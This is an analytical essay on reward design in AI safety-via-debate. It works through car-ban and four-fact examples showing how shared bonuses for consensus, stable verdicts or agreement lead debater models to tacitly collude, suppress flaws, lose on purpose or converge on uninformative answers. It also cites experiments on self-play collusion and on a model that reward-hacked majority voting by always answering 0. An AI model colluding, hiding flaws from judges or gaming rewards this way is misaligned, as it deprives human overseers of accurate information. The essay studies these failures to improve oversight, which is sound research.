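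The margin is small, and reading the numbers differently reverses the result. If the 5% means that Bob wins 55% of all debates, including those in which the judge is confused, he should speak even when confusion makes both debaters lose. The penalty is also larger for a debater who is ahead than for one who is behind. Suppose Bob starts with a 30% chance of winning, and speaking raises this to 35% whenever the judge isn't confused. His overall chance of winning if he speaks is 0.9 × 0.35 = 0.315, which is more than the 0.30 he gets by keeping quiet. On these assumptions, silence is the better choice once his initial chance of winning is above 45%, and self-play tends to keep the debaters near 50%.

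A constant total doesn't guarantee that Bob will speak either, because a judge might blame him for the confusion and award the debate to Alice. The rewards would still add up to 1, but Bob would again earn 0.495 by speaking. His silence would not be collusion, since he and Alice could not both gain from it, but the judge would still miss the flaw. The usual remedy is to treat confusion as a draw, which keeps the total constant without blaming either debater.

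Penalties for inconclusive discussions and rewards for good joint solutions might well help people who want to settle a question together. Kovařík therefore suggests that anyone who wants to change the rules of debate should imagine the debaters as greedy and extremely clever people, and ask whether the change gives them a conflict of interest.

### A worked example with four facts

Feature debate, the model in which debaters reveal facts from a list, also shows what happens when rewards are not opposed. Suppose the answer to a question is the average of four facts, each worth 0 or 1. Two are worth 1 and two are worth 0, so the true answer is 0.5. Alice and Bob know all four, but each can reveal only one. The judge counts every unseen fact as 0.5.

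Suppose each debater loses reward only for the distance between their own answer and the judge's final belief. Alice and Bob can both answer 0.75 and reveal the two ones. The judge then believes (1 + 1 + 0.5 + 0.5)/4 = 0.75. Both answers match the judge's belief, so both debaters earn the maximum reward of zero. Neither has stated a false fact, but the judge's belief is off by 0.25.

Two honest debaters could also earn the maximum by answering 0.5 and revealing a one and a zero, so the reward doesn't favour the misleading pair. But the misleading pair has no reason to change, because Alice would still earn zero if she switched to the truth. If both debaters also received a small bonus for a verdict further from 0.5, the misleading pair would earn more than the honest one.

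The rule that Kovařík and Carey actually use avoids this, because it also rewards each debater for the opponent's distance. If Bob still answers 0.75 and reveals a one, Alice can answer 0.5 and reveal a zero. The judge then believes (1 + 0 + 0.5 + 0.5)/4 = 0.5. Alice's distance is zero and Bob's is 0.25, so she earns 0.25, whereas she would have earned nothing by going along with him. The speaking order makes no difference, because if Bob revealed a zero instead, he would only move the judge further from his own answer.

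If both had answered 0.5, she would have lost 0.25 by switching to 0.75, because Bob could have revealed a zero.

| | Reward depends on own distance only | Reward depends on both distances |
|---|---|---|
| Both answer 0.75 and reveal the two ones | 0 each | 0 each |
| Alice answers 0.5 and reveals a zero, Bob answers 0.75 and reveals a one | Alice 0, Bob −0.25 | Alice +0.25, Bob −0.25 |

The correction amounts to subtracting Bob's original reward from Alice's, and hers from his. This removes the common half and doubles the opposed half. The same subtraction works for any pair of rewards. It cancels a consensus bonus, for example, because both debaters receive the same amount. Developers therefore can't keep a shared term as an incentive and still have opposed rewards.

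### How training finds silence

Debaters can learn to stay silent without understanding the reward formula. In the car ban example with λ equal to 1, Bob sometimes mentions the ring road early in training and sometimes doesn't. His average reward is 0.55 + 0.9 = 1.45 when he mentions it and 0.5 + 1 = 1.50 when he doesn't, so training gradually makes him mention it less.

Luck affects the reward in any single debate far more than this difference of 0.05. If the judge only picks a winner, it takes about 800 debates of each kind before the difference is twice its standard error. But the effects of luck average out over many debates, leaving the shared term's consistent push towards silence. Under self-play, what the model learns as Bob can also affect how it argues as Alice.

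The opening answers may then get worse too. Once Bob stops mentioning the ring road, Alice loses nothing by proposing a plan that ignores it. That flaw may reach users, who see only the opening answer.

An early video game experiment shows how a change in reward alone can produce coordination. *Multiagent Cooperation and Competition with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Tampuu, Matiisen et al., 2015) trained two separate neural networks to play Pong, in which each player moves a paddle to hit a ball past the other. Each network had access only to the screen and its own rewards. Under the usual rules, a player gains 1 point for scoring and loses 1 for missing the ball. The experiment kept the penalty for missing and lowered the reward for scoring in steps, from +1 to −1. At −1, both players lose a point whenever either misses, so their interests are identical.

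When scoring earned zero or negative reward, the players first became slower to serve, because they had learned not to start a rally that could only lose them points. They took around 400 frames or more to put the ball back into play, roughly the time it takes for a random move to launch it, compared with about 114 frames under the usual rules.

The average rally stayed between four and eight hits until the reward for scoring fell to −0.75, when it jumped to about 410. At −1 the average was 655, though rally length varied widely between games. In some games both players moved to the top edge of the screen and passed the ball back and forth in a straight line. Nobody had programmed them to do this, and they had no way to discuss it.

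Language models also respond to shared interests. In *Efficacy of Language Model Self-Play in Non-Zero-Sum Games*, Liao, Tomlin and Klein (2024) had two copies of GPT-3.5 divide a set of books, hats and balls that each copy valued differently. Each copy's reward was its own score plus a multiple of the other's. The multiple was −1 for strict competition, 0 when only its own score counted, and 1 for full cooperation. After each round of games, the researchers trained the model further on the dialogues that earned above-average rewards.

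When each copy cared only about its own score, the share of games that ended in a valid agreement rose from 6.8% to 96.4% over ten rounds. With full cooperation, it rose from 6.8% to 91.0%. The first result is more relevant to debate. Neither copy earned anything from the other's score, but they had a common interest in agreeing because both got zero if they failed, much as both debaters lose when the judge is confused. Part of the improvement came from learning the rules, and reaching an agreement in a negotiation doesn't involve deceiving anyone. Under strict competition, the models improved at reaching agreements with their own copies but not against GPT-4.

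### Learning to cooperate at a low weight

In these two experiments, a player could often do better by cooperating, even without any threat or promise. Cooperation is harder in the prisoner's dilemma that arises when λ is small, because each debater gains by speaking up. The debaters can keep quiet together only if speaking up lowers their later rewards.

*Self-Play Q-Learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Bertrand, Duque and colleagues, 2023) proves that a simple learner can learn to collude by playing against itself. The learner uses Q-learning, which keeps a running estimate of how much each action is worth in each situation. It remembers only what both players did in the previous round. At first it always "defects", which in a debate would mean raising the flaw.

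The proof assumes that the learner starts with overly optimistic estimates. Repeated defection earns less than expected, so its estimated value falls until cooperation looks better. Both players use the same estimates, so they try cooperation at the same time and receive a higher reward. After some switching back and forth, they settle on "win-stay, lose-shift", a rule under which they cooperate if both did the same thing in the last round and defect otherwise. A player who defects alone therefore gains once and then faces a round of mutual defection.

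With the debate rewards in the λ = 0.25 example, a debater who breaks this rule gains 0.025 now and loses 0.05 in the next debate. The rule can therefore last only if a debater gives the next debate more than half as much weight as the current one. But in the 2018 proposal, each debate is an independent game. If training credits a statement only with the reward from its own debate, punishment in a later debate cannot deter a debater from speaking. Alice could still retaliate in her next turn within the same debate, but nobody can retaliate there against the last speaker.

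Markets provide more evidence about learning in such situations. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) describes an experiment by Calvano and colleagues in which Q-learning programs, given only their own past profits, learned to charge high prices and punish price cuts. Later researchers got similar prices from programs that had explored too little, or through quirks of the learning method, so high prices don't always mean that the programs are punishing price cuts. *AI agents in Algorithmic Electricity Markets* (2026) reports signs of tacit collusion among simulated electricity bidders that were not told to collude, especially where the network limited power flow.

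Results with the methods commonly used to train language models are more reassuring. These are mostly policy-gradient methods, which raise the probability of actions that earned more than expected. *Persistent Partners Raise Prices Among Learning Agents* (2026) trained a language-model pricing agent this way in many configurations and never saw tacit collusion, although it did not design these runs as a formal comparison. In a simplified version without the language model, policy gradient reached collusion at none of 265 test points, while Q-learning did reach it. However, the policy-gradient agent could sustain collusion that the researchers had installed, provided it nearly always chose its most probable action.

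Tran and Yu directly tested whether trained agents punish each other (*Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, 2026). They copied a running market, forced one agent in the copy to break ranks, and checked whether its rival reacted. In a pricing game, a small language model trained against itself ended up close to the competitive price within 50 training steps. It did not learn to form a cartel, even when its training took later profits into account.

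In a trading game, however, copies of the same model could earn about as much as a cartel while ignoring each other. The model had learned to always order exactly the value in its prompt, and it did the same when it traded alone. Tran and Yu conclude that reinforcement learning teaches these models whatever behavior their training rivals reward, but only if the models readily try it. The models did not learn in any run that a costly price war would deter a cheating rival, because they hardly ever tried one.

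Keeping quiet about a flaw is much easier to try than a price war, because a debater does it whenever it talks about something else, such as cleaner air. If the shared reward term is weighted heavily enough, the omission immediately raises the debater's reward, and training can make it a habit without either debater threatening or even noticing the other.

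## Paying debaters for a unanimous or stable verdict

A developer could give both debaters a bonus when judge consensus or verdict stability is high. Although both would receive the same amount whoever won, the bonus changes how much each vote is worth to them, because debaters influence both measures by winning and losing votes.

### What a consensus bonus does to the losing side

Let v be the fraction of votes for Alice, as before. A simple measure of consensus is |2v − 1|, which is 0 when the judges split evenly and 1 when they are unanimous. If the bonus has weight λ, the rewards are:

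- Alice: v + λ|2v − 1|
- Bob: (1 − v) + λ|2v − 1|

When Alice is ahead, |2v − 1| equals 2v − 1, so Bob's reward is (1 − λ) − (1 − 2λ)v, compared with 1 − v without the bonus. The bonus therefore reduces the effect of each vote on Bob's reward to (1 − 2λ) times what it would otherwise be.

Suppose a debater losing to Alice earns his share of the votes plus λ times her winning margin. With ten judges, each vote is worth 0.1 to him when λ is 0, 0.05 when λ is 0.25, and 0.02 when λ is 0.4. At λ = 0.5, his reward no longer depends on how badly he loses, and above that he earns more by losing by a wider margin. At λ = 0.6, for example, he earns 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.54 when Alice gets 70% of the votes, and 0.1 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.58 when she gets 90%.

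Alice's stake grows to (1 + 2λ) times its former size, and Bob's shrinks by the same amount. This could be useful if Alice is right, because she has more reason to make her case clear to every judge. But the bonus gives more incentive to whoever is ahead, right or wrong. Irving and colleagues worried that if Alice opens with a false statement the judge already believes, nothing Bob says may change the judge's mind. Bob, the honest debater, then starts behind, and the bonus weakens his incentive to catch up.

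### Losing on purpose

With opposed rewards, evenly matched debaters gain nothing by taking turns to lose on purpose. They do gain if each debater receives a bonus of λ when the judges are unanimous. If both try to win, they split the judges and earn 0.5 each. If one gives in and the panel is unanimous, the winner earns 1 + λ and the loser earns λ, so debaters who take turns average 0.5 + λ.

If the debaters take turns losing, their average reward at λ = 0.25 rises from 0.5 to 0.75. The debater whose turn it is to lose would still do better by arguing to a draw, which gives a reward of 0.5 instead of 0.25, so the two would have to learn to cooperate.

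At λ = 0.6 the debaters no longer need to, because the reward for a crushing defeat is 0.6 and the reward for a draw is only 0.5. Each debater would prefer the other to give in, but would rather give in than draw. They can use any shared signal to decide who gives in, such as speaking order, with the first speaker winning every time.

### What the car-ban debaters would leave out

Suppose Alice argues for the car ban before ten judges, and Bob argues for waiting until the ring road can handle the traffic. If Bob sticks to minor complaints, such as the cost of new road signs, he gets one vote. If he explains the rush-hour queue, three more judges follow the argument and vote for him, and he loses six to four.

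| Weight λ | Bob's reward if he keeps quiet | Bob's reward if he explains the queue | Change in Alice's reward if he explains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.40 | −0.30 |
| 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.45 | −0.45 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | −0.60 |
| 0.6 | 0.58 | 0.52 | −0.66 |

At λ = 0.6, both debaters earn more if the council never hears about the queue. Bob would still raise an objection that could win him the debate, but only if he expected it to win at least six of the ten votes. An objection that persuades two to five judges lowers his reward, because he loses more from the reduced consensus than he gains from the votes. This is the exposure rule from the previous section applied to a panel.

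The same applies to the part of the question that has no right answer. A car ban is hardest on people who cannot easily use a bus, such as a carer who visits several patients a day. Some judges will consider this decisive and others will not, however good the evidence. The council needs to know about such disagreements before it votes. But raising the topic can only lose Alice votes, and it is worthwhile for Bob only if it wins him the majority. Both would do better to discuss things that everyone values, such as cleaner air.

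Bob can also lose clearly by choosing a worse answer at the start. If he proposes banning buses as well as cars, the whole panel will vote for Alice, he will earn 0.6, and nobody will have tested her plan.

### A bonus for a stable verdict

Suppose the judges vote after the opening answers and again after each round. One simple score for verdict stability is

S = 1 − (R + O + J)

where

- R is the total movement of the vote share across rounds, |v₁ − v₀| + |v₂ − v₁| and so on, with v₀ the share after the opening answers
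- O is the difference between the final vote share and the share when the debaters speak in the opposite order
- J is the difference between the final vote share and the share when the judges repeat their judgment

S is 1 if nothing changes the vote, and it can fall below zero if the vote changes a lot. Both debaters receive λS on top of their share of the votes.

Suppose Alice leads by eight votes to two. In her last statement she mentions that her traffic figures are daily averages, and Bob has one statement left. If he explains why averages are misleading here, he wins over five judges and wins the debate. His vote share and R both rise by 0.5, which changes his reward by 0.5 − 0.5λ and Alice's by −0.5 − 0.5λ. At any positive λ, the two earn more in total if he says nothing. But Bob will keep quiet only if λ is above 1, so even a fairly large bonus would not stop him from raising an objection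 this strong.

The threshold is lower if Alice has a good reply but no time to give it. Suppose she could win back two judges if the speaking order were reversed and she had the last word. The objection then also raises O by 0.2, and Bob gets a higher reward by staying silent once λ exceeds 0.71.

Objections that Alice does answer are much easier to suppress, because the votes move twice:

| What the objection does | Change in Bob's vote share | Total movement | Silence pays Bob if λ exceeds |
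|---|---|---|---|
| Wins five judges, and Alice has no reply | +0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Wins four judges, and Alice's reply wins back two | +0.2 | 0.6 | 0.33 |
| Wins four judges, and Alice's reply wins back three | +0.1 | 0.7 | 0.14 |

In the last row, the judges hear a serious objection and a good answer to it. Most of them end up with the verdict they started with, but for better reasons. This is a large part of what debate is supposed to achieve, but even a small stability bonus gives Bob a lower reward if he raises the objection.

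The bonus also rewards repetition, because repeating a point the judges have already heard changes no votes and earns both debaters the full bonus. Suppose a new argument is equally likely to win Bob two judges or lose him one. On average it gains him 0.05 of the vote but shifts the vote by 0.15 in one direction or the other, so he does better by repeating an old point once λ exceeds 0.33.

Finally, the score doesn't count votes that a debater wins before the first measurement. Each debater therefore has a reason to put the most persuasive material into the opening answer and say little that matters afterwards. This gives more weight to first impressions, which can dominate a judgment even when later evidence should change it. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026), Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues had 369 people judge AI debates about four detective stories. In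 most versions, the researchers had rewritten one side's arguments to exploit a bias in human judgment. This moved verdicts towards that side by 8.6 percentage points on average, whether it was accusing the real culprit or an innocent suspect. The versions that exploited anchoring, the tendency to rely too heavily on the first information received, moved verdicts by an estimated 9.2 points, but too few people saw them to rule out chance.

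### A check on the debate, or a payment to the debaters

In their 2018 proposal, Irving and colleagues wanted researchers to measure convergence. Debates have to be reasonably short, so they wanted to check that the judge's opinion has settled by the last statement. The result does not affect either debater's reward.

Zero-sum rewards make a stable verdict much more informative. If Bob earns more for every vote he takes from Alice and the judges still don't change their votes, he has probably run out of good objections. If he also earns a bonus when their votes stay the same, he may have stopped trying, and the verdict would look just as stable.

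The 2018 check also applies only to the end of a debate. In the vacation example, the judge may switch from Bali to Alaska and back, and these changes are how the judge learns what matters. A single judge who changed sides twice would give the debate an R of 2, and so a stability score of −1 at best.

A developer might therefore pay only for a stable vote in the last round. Bob would then have a reason to raise his objections early, while Alice could still answer them. But he can't object to the daily averages before she mentions them. Alice would also have a reason to save her weakest claims for late in the debate, when Bob would lose part of his bonus by answering them.

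The bonus is hard to fix by rewarding only correct changes of mind. *Beyond Solo and Consistency* (2026) trains a system that decides which messages agents should pass to one another over several rounds. Its reward is +2a when a message turns a wrong answer into a correct one and −2a when it does the reverse, where a is larger in later rounds. An answer that stays wrong earns a small penalty. This reward can distinguish corrections from mistakes only because the developers have the answer key. On the car ban, a program can count how many judges changed their minds, but it cannot check whether they were right to.

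Prover-estimator debate keeps the rewards opposed and instead requires the argument made by Alice, the prover, to be stable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues show that if she has no stable argument, her expected reward falls below a known threshold. Developers can therefore tell from her average reward whether training has worked, without rewarding either debater for a stable verdict.

### When an unsettled verdict is the honest one

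Kovařík and Carey describe a debate in which the judge changes sides with every statement. The question is again whether a list contains an odd number of "yes" facts (the XOR function), but this time "yes" facts are rare.

Suppose a judge must decide whether the number of "yes" facts is odd or even. There are eleven facts, each with a 1% chance of being "yes", and all eleven are "yes". At first the judge expects no "yes" facts and gives "odd" a 10% chance. When a debater reveals one "yes", the judge expects it to be the only one, and the chance of "odd" rises to 91%. A second "yes" lowers it to 8%, and a third raises it to 93%. The judge reasons correctly and is confident at every step.

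The swings in this debate correctly show observers that the verdict depends on where the debate stops and that the question is not settled. Debaters who earn a stability bonus could easily remove the swings by revealing facts unrelated to the list. The judge would then stay at 10% throughout, and this stable, confident verdict would be wrong because the true answer is "odd".

The earlier version of this question, where "yes" and "no" are equally likely, would also get a full stability score, because the judge learns nothing and stays at 50%.

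Kovařík and Carey prove that if both debaters in feature debate play optimally, the one who speaks last gains the distance between the two answers. For example, if Alice answers 0.8 and Bob answers 0.4, whoever speaks last gains 0.4. Both answers are then optimal for the debaters, although at least one must be wrong by 0.2 or more. Kovařík and Carey conclude that if reversing the speaking order changes the rewards a lot, the debate is probably far from favouring the truth.

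The rule is useful because it can be applied without an answer key. It would stop working if debaters lost reward for order effects, because whoever spoke last could remove the effect by not using the final turn to persuade the judge. Debaters could still lead the judge to 0.4 or to 0.8, but nobody would see this in the verdicts.

Kovařík and Carey mention in a footnote that real debates may instead favour the first speaker, because a first impression can anchor a judge. However, the AI judges in the 2025 debates by Carro and colleagues tended to favour the second speaker. Developers can reduce either bias without paying the debaters to hide it. Irving and colleagues suggest letting both debaters speak at the same time, or giving one side extra points, as in Go, where the player who moves second receives them.

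### When unanimity is a good sign

A unanimous verdict can still be useful evidence when the debaters aren't rewarded for producing one. If a debater wants every vote he can get and wins none, his case is probably weak.

Panels are also right more often when they are unanimous. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine AI models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The majority matched the most common human answer on 72.0% of all 1,000 items and on 90.9% of the 319 items where all nine models agreed. Unanimous verdicts are therefore a good place to start when deciding which verdicts to trust.

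But nine judges who made their mistakes independently would have been right on 99.99% of the unanimous items. Kohli measures the shortfall with a standard formula for the number of independent votes that a panel is worth:

k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

Here k is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.39, the panel is equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes. Adding more judges of the same kind would hardly help, because the formula never exceeds 1/ρ, or about 2.6.

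Newer models make fewer mistakes but share more of them. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on choosing the better of two responses. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time. Their errors had a correlation of 0.56, and all three made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. On a second set of comparisons, about safety, average accuracy fell to 71% and the correlation was 0.60. The models come from three companies, so choosing judges from several providers does not prevent shared errors.

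Adding weaker open-weight models to a group of six frontier judges roughly doubled the number of independent votes, from 1.9 to 3.8. But the majority vote of the three models from different companies was still slightly more accurate than that of the mixed panel, 93.3% against 91.5%.

A debater can exploit a mistake that all the judges share. If none of them distrusts a daily average, Alice can win over the whole panel with one misleading figure. Opposed rewards still leave her tempted to do this, but they give Bob a reason to explain the mistake to even one judge. A consensus bonus weakens that reason because it rewards Bob when the judges are unanimously wrong.

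### Judges who vote separately

Unanimity is most informative before the judges have seen one another's opinions. Shu (2026), in *Unanimity Without Persuasion*, had seven AI judges from different providers decide whether computer programs were correct. They first voted alone and were unanimous on 39.5% of the 291 programs. The panel made 24 mistakes, 16 of them on split votes, so disagreement was a useful warning of error.

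Each judge then saw the others' verdicts and short extracts from their reasoning. Unanimity rose to 95.2% after one round, while accuracy improved by less than a percentage point. After three rounds the panel still made 22 mistakes, all unanimous. Debaters would receive a consensus bonus based on such votes in nearly every debate, good or bad.

Much of the change did not even require discussion. When Shu simply asked the judges to look again, without showing them any other opinion, unanimity rose by about 80% as much. (The 291 programs were easier than average, because Shu dropped any for which a judge's reply was unreadable.)

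Forcing judges to agree can also make them less accurate. In the 2026 experiments by Carro and colleagues, group accuracy fell from 49.0% to 44.0% when three copies of the same model had to reach a joint verdict after a debate. Judges in the minority changed their answer 53.8% of the time, and judges in the majority 5.1%. In panels of identical models that did not have to agree, judges in a correct minority gave up the right answer more often than judges in a wrong minority adopted it. Panels of different models showed the opposite pattern.

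The results for people are more encouraging. When human judges voted separately, their simple-majority verdict was correct 43.1% of the time before the debate and 62.5% after it. Of all individual judgments after a debate, 61.3% were correct, compared with 75.0% of those with a stated confidence of at least 85 out of 100. Letting the judges talk afterwards did not improve their accuracy.

### Stability on factual, political and moral questions

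Evidence on stability is more mixed, partly because a verdict can be stable for several reasons. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) studied debates about code and logic puzzles and found that most of the benefit came from the critic's opening position. Later rebuttals neither improved nor worsened the verdict, so a stable verdict in such a debate may show only that the later rounds added nothing.

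An additional statement can matter a lot when the judge is weaker. In one of their mathematics experiments, Kenton and colleagues deliberately weakened the judge, and Bob's criticism then swayed it easily. Letting Alice reply raised accuracy almost to that of the normal judge without a reply. If the reply works by undoing the effect of bad criticism, a stability bonus would discourage the changes of verdict that improve accuracy.

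In political debates too, movement between rounds may make the outcome less dependent on who speaks first. *Revealing Political Bias in LLMs through Structured Multi-Agent Debate* (2025) had a neutral, a Republican and a Democratic agent discuss abortion, climate change and gun violence in all six speaking orders. All three agents started out further to the right when the Republican spoke first, and further to the left when the Democrat did. By the closing remarks, the difference had mostly disappeared. These were the agents' own attitudes, not a judge's verdict. Stability across speaking orders is a good sign here, but stability across rounds would have meant that the effect of speaking order persisted.

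No published experiment appears to have trained debaters with a bonus for agreement among judges or for a stable verdict. The prediction that they would learn to hold back arguments that might divide the judges or change the verdict is therefore based on the reward formulas and on experiments with other kinds of shared reward.

In the closest experiment on moral questions, De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet of Google DeepMind (2026, *Consistency Is Not Validity*) trained a small Gemma model on 156 dilemmas from classic novels. The model wrote eight arguments for each dilemma, then judged which argument in each pair was better. It saw every pair in both orders, and the pair counted as a tie if its preference changed with the order. Training rewarded the arguments that won these comparisons, so it did not directly reward stable moral verdicts, and no two debaters shared a bonus.

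Training nevertheless made the model's moral verdicts more stable. On ambiguous dilemmas from a separate test, reversing the order of the options changed its answer in 6.6% of cases, down from 14.3%. Its judgment did not improve to match:

| Test | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Answer changes when the options are reversed | 14.3% | 6.6% |
| Sides with whoever tells the story, from both sides of a conflict | 45.3% | 44.0% |
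| Accepts the user's framing of a problem | 5.2% | 7.5% |
| Picks the correct moral of a fable | 56.5% | 53.4% |

The pattern recurred in two variants of the training, although De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues ran each version only once. They suggest that a model rewarded for reaching verdicts learns to take the easiest premise available, usually the one in the prompt. The model also became a less consistent judge outside its own dilemmas. When it compared arguments written by people, reversing their order changed its preference in 38.5% of cases, up from 29.9% before training.

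## Paying debaters to agree with each other

Developers could also reward the debaters for agreeing with each other, regardless of the judges' verdicts. Under a match bonus, both debaters receive λ if they end with the same answer and nothing otherwise. Under a persistence bonus, a debater earns more if it changes its answer less often between rounds.

Either both debaters get a match bonus or neither does, so the rewards no longer add up to a fixed total. The same is true of a persistence bonus, even if each debater earns it separately, because both could collect the full amount by never conceding a point. If developers offer both bonuses and the debaters start with different answers, the match bonus rewards giving in and the persistence bonus rewards holding out. The debaters do best by giving the same answer at the start and keeping it, which settles the debate before either has made an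 argument.

### The price of breaking ranks

Suppose Alice and Bob both endorse the car ban and split the votes evenly, so each earns 0.5 plus the match bonus λ. If Bob instead answers that the ban should wait until the ring road can handle the traffic, he loses the bonus and earns only his share of the votes. He gains by disagreeing only if that share is above 0.5 + λ.

With λ at 0.1, he gains by disagreeing only if he convinces more than six of the ten judges. At 0.3 he needs more than eight, and at 0.5 he gains nothing even if he convinces all ten. A consensus bonus is better for him here because he can still earn it by convincing the whole panel, whereas he loses the match bonus as soon as he disagrees, however good his argument is.

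The same calculation applies when the shared answer is true, so a large match bonus also stops a debater from abandoning the truth for a clever lie. With opposed rewards and judges who can follow the argument, sharing the truth is an equilibrium and sharing a lie is not. Once λ is above 0.5, sharing a lie becomes an equilibrium too.

### Many ways to match

Suppose the match bonus is the entire reward. If the possible answers on the car ban are "now", "later" and "never", the debaters can agree in three ways, and each is an equilibrium because a debater who switches alone loses the whole reward. Over ten such questions, they could settle on any of 3¹⁰ = 59,049 sets of shared answers, all of which earn the full reward. If each question has one right answer, only one of those sets is entirely correct, and the reward doesn't favour it over the others.

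In practice, each player in such games tends to pick whatever they expect the other to pick. For two copies of one model, that is likely to be the most obvious answer. "Cleaner air is worth it" is easier to predict than an answer based on a calculation about rush-hour queues, because the other copy may not have done the calculation or may have made a mistake.

Rewarding debaters for agreeing can give them a strong incentive to ignore their own findings. Suppose one traffic proposal in ten has a hidden rush-hour flaw. Two debaters check every proposal privately, and each check is right 80% of the time, independently of the other. Their reports match on 68% of proposals if both report what they find, but on all of them if both always report "no flaw".

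Honest reporting isn't an equilibrium. Each debater's check flags a flaw in 26% of proposals (a real flaw in 8% and a false alarm in 18%), but both checks flag one in only 10%. So when Alice's check flags a flaw, the chance that Bob's has too is 10/26, or 38%. If Bob reports honestly, Alice is more likely to match him by staying silent.

### Peer prediction

Economists have studied this problem as peer prediction. A peer-prediction scheme pays people according to how their reports relate to other people's when nobody can check the truth. Designers of these schemes have long known that simply rewarding matches discourages unusual reports. One remedy is to pay more for a match on a rare report.

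In the traffic example, let a match on "flaw" pay 2 and a match on "no flaw" pay 1. If Alice finds a flaw and Bob is honest, she now expects 0.77 from reporting it and 0.62 from denying it. If she finds none, she expects 0.78 from saying so and 0.43 from inventing one. Honesty has become an equilibrium, but it is still not the best-paid one:

| What both debaters do | Average reward if every match pays 1 | Average reward if a match on "flaw" pays 2 |
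|---|---|---|
| Report what they find | 0.68 | 0.78 |
| Always report "no flaw" | 1 | 1 |
| Always report "flaw" | 1 | 2 |

The last two rows are equilibria because neither debater gains by leaving them, but the reports in them contain no information about the proposal. The designer also had to know how common flaws are and how reliable the checks are, because honesty is an equilibrium only if the reward for matching on "flaw" is between about 1.6 and 3.6.

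Gao, Mao, Chen and Adams tested such a scheme on people in *Trick or Treat* (2014), the first controlled online experiment with peer prediction. Groups of players played a repeated game in real time, and each player's pay depended on how their reports compared with the others'. The players coordinated on uninformative reports. Truth-telling did not stand out as the natural choice, even in versions of the game where some uninformative equilibria did not exist or were unattractive. Without peer prediction, most players consistently told the truth.

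Gao and colleagues suggest that these schemes may do harm when telling the truth takes about as little effort as strategic reporting. That condition doesn't quite fit debate, because a debater has to find a flaw before it can report it. It therefore needs an incentive to look, which a flat reward would not provide. Opposed rewards provide that incentive as long as the judges can understand what the debater finds.

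Later peer-prediction schemes deal with constant answers by subtracting a second term. Debaters earn 1 if they match on the same question and lose 1 if Alice's answer to one question matches Bob's answer to a different one. A pair that always says "no flaw" then earns zero, while the honest pair earns about 0.065 on average. But if both debaters repeat whatever the daily traffic averages suggest, and the averages suggest a flaw in 26% of proposals, they earn 0.385 on average, about six times as much as the honest pair. They match on every proposal, and because their answers vary between proposals, the second term cancels only part of their reward. The correction removes the reward for answers that ignore the question, but not for an obvious mistake that both debaters make on the same questions.

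### A team trained to agree

The most direct experiment with rewards for agreement comes from multi-agent debate. In *The Value of Variance*, Tang, Meng and colleagues (2026) trained groups of models to keep their answers steady, agree and end with a confident vote. Their main group had five language models from different families. Each model answered alone, then read and criticised the others' answers over five rounds. A majority vote decided the final answer without a judge, and no model gained from another's loss.

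Each model's reward was a weighted sum of four terms:

α·r_intra + β·r_inter + γ·r_sys + w·r_task

- r_intra = 1 − F, where F is the rate at which the models change their answers from one round to the next
- r_inter = 1 − C, where C is the share of pairs that disagree, averaged over all rounds including the first
- r_sys = 1 − (H + D + L)/3, where H measures how widely the final answers are spread, D is 1 unless the final vote is unanimous, and L is the share of models whose removal would change the outcome
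- r_task = 1 if the majority answer matches the answer key, and 0 otherwise

Each term has the same value for every model in the group, and only the weights differ. Models that wavered more in a trial run got larger weights on the first three terms and a smaller weight on being right. Because C covers every round, agreeing early earns more than agreeing after a long argument.

With five models, accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, rose from 68.4% before training to 92.3% after it. Accuracy also rose on questions about common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) and on everyday knowledge (CommonsenseQA). Tang and colleagues then retrained the group several times, leaving out one term each time:

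| Training | GSM8K | TruthfulQA | CommonsenseQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.4% | 71.8% | 75.4% |
| All four terms | 92.3% | 88.7% | 91.5% |
| Without r_intra | 86.5% | 83.2% | 85.8% |
| Without r_inter | 88.2% | 85.4% | 87.2% |
| Without r_sys | 84.8% | 81.5% | 83.6% |

All of these runs include r_task and none uses it alone, so the table can't show how much of the gain comes from the answer key. It does show that each agreement term adds something when the answer key is also used, up to 7.5 percentage points on GSM8K.

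The answer key matters because a group that gives the same wrong answer from the first round to the last gets full marks on the first three terms and loses only r_task. On the car ban, developers would have to drop that term, and the group would lose no reward by agreeing on a bad plan. Tang and colleagues warn that "stability alone is not sufficient" and say they added the correctness reward so that training reinforces stability only when the answer is right. In the negotiation training by Anantaprayoon and colleagues, an outside model's score for the written solution served a similar purpose.

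The experiment does give a good reason to make models steadier, since a model that gives in too easily is a poor check on a dishonest one. When one of the five models deliberately planted subtle errors, the untrained group's accuracy on GSM8K fell to 54.9%, while the trained group still reached 79.6%. But this training could teach models when to hold firm because it used an answer key to tell justified changes of mind from unjustified ones.

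### When every answer became 0

Majority-vote training, which rewards a model for giving its own most common answer, tests the match bonus by itself, without an answer key. It is only indirect evidence about two debaters, because the samples come from one model with no opponent or judge. In a debate, the judge's votes can work against the match bonus.

Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, trained several small models this way, using the most common of 16 answers to each question as the target. Qwen2.5-3B, a general-purpose model with three billion parameters, improved on science questions at first, then collapsed after about 500 training steps.

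At step 846, the model answered 0 to every problem. When asked how to prepare a sugar solution, it correctly worked out that the solution needed 68.4 grams of sugar, and when asked for the maximum speed of a wheel, it derived the right formula. Both times it then gave 0 as its final answer. It received the full reward of 1.0 because all the samples agreed.

This is the "always report the same thing" equilibrium from peer prediction, and the model reached it without a second player. The model could still solve the problems, since its working contained the solutions. A debater trained on a match bonus might similarly discuss the ring road at length and still endorse the ban.

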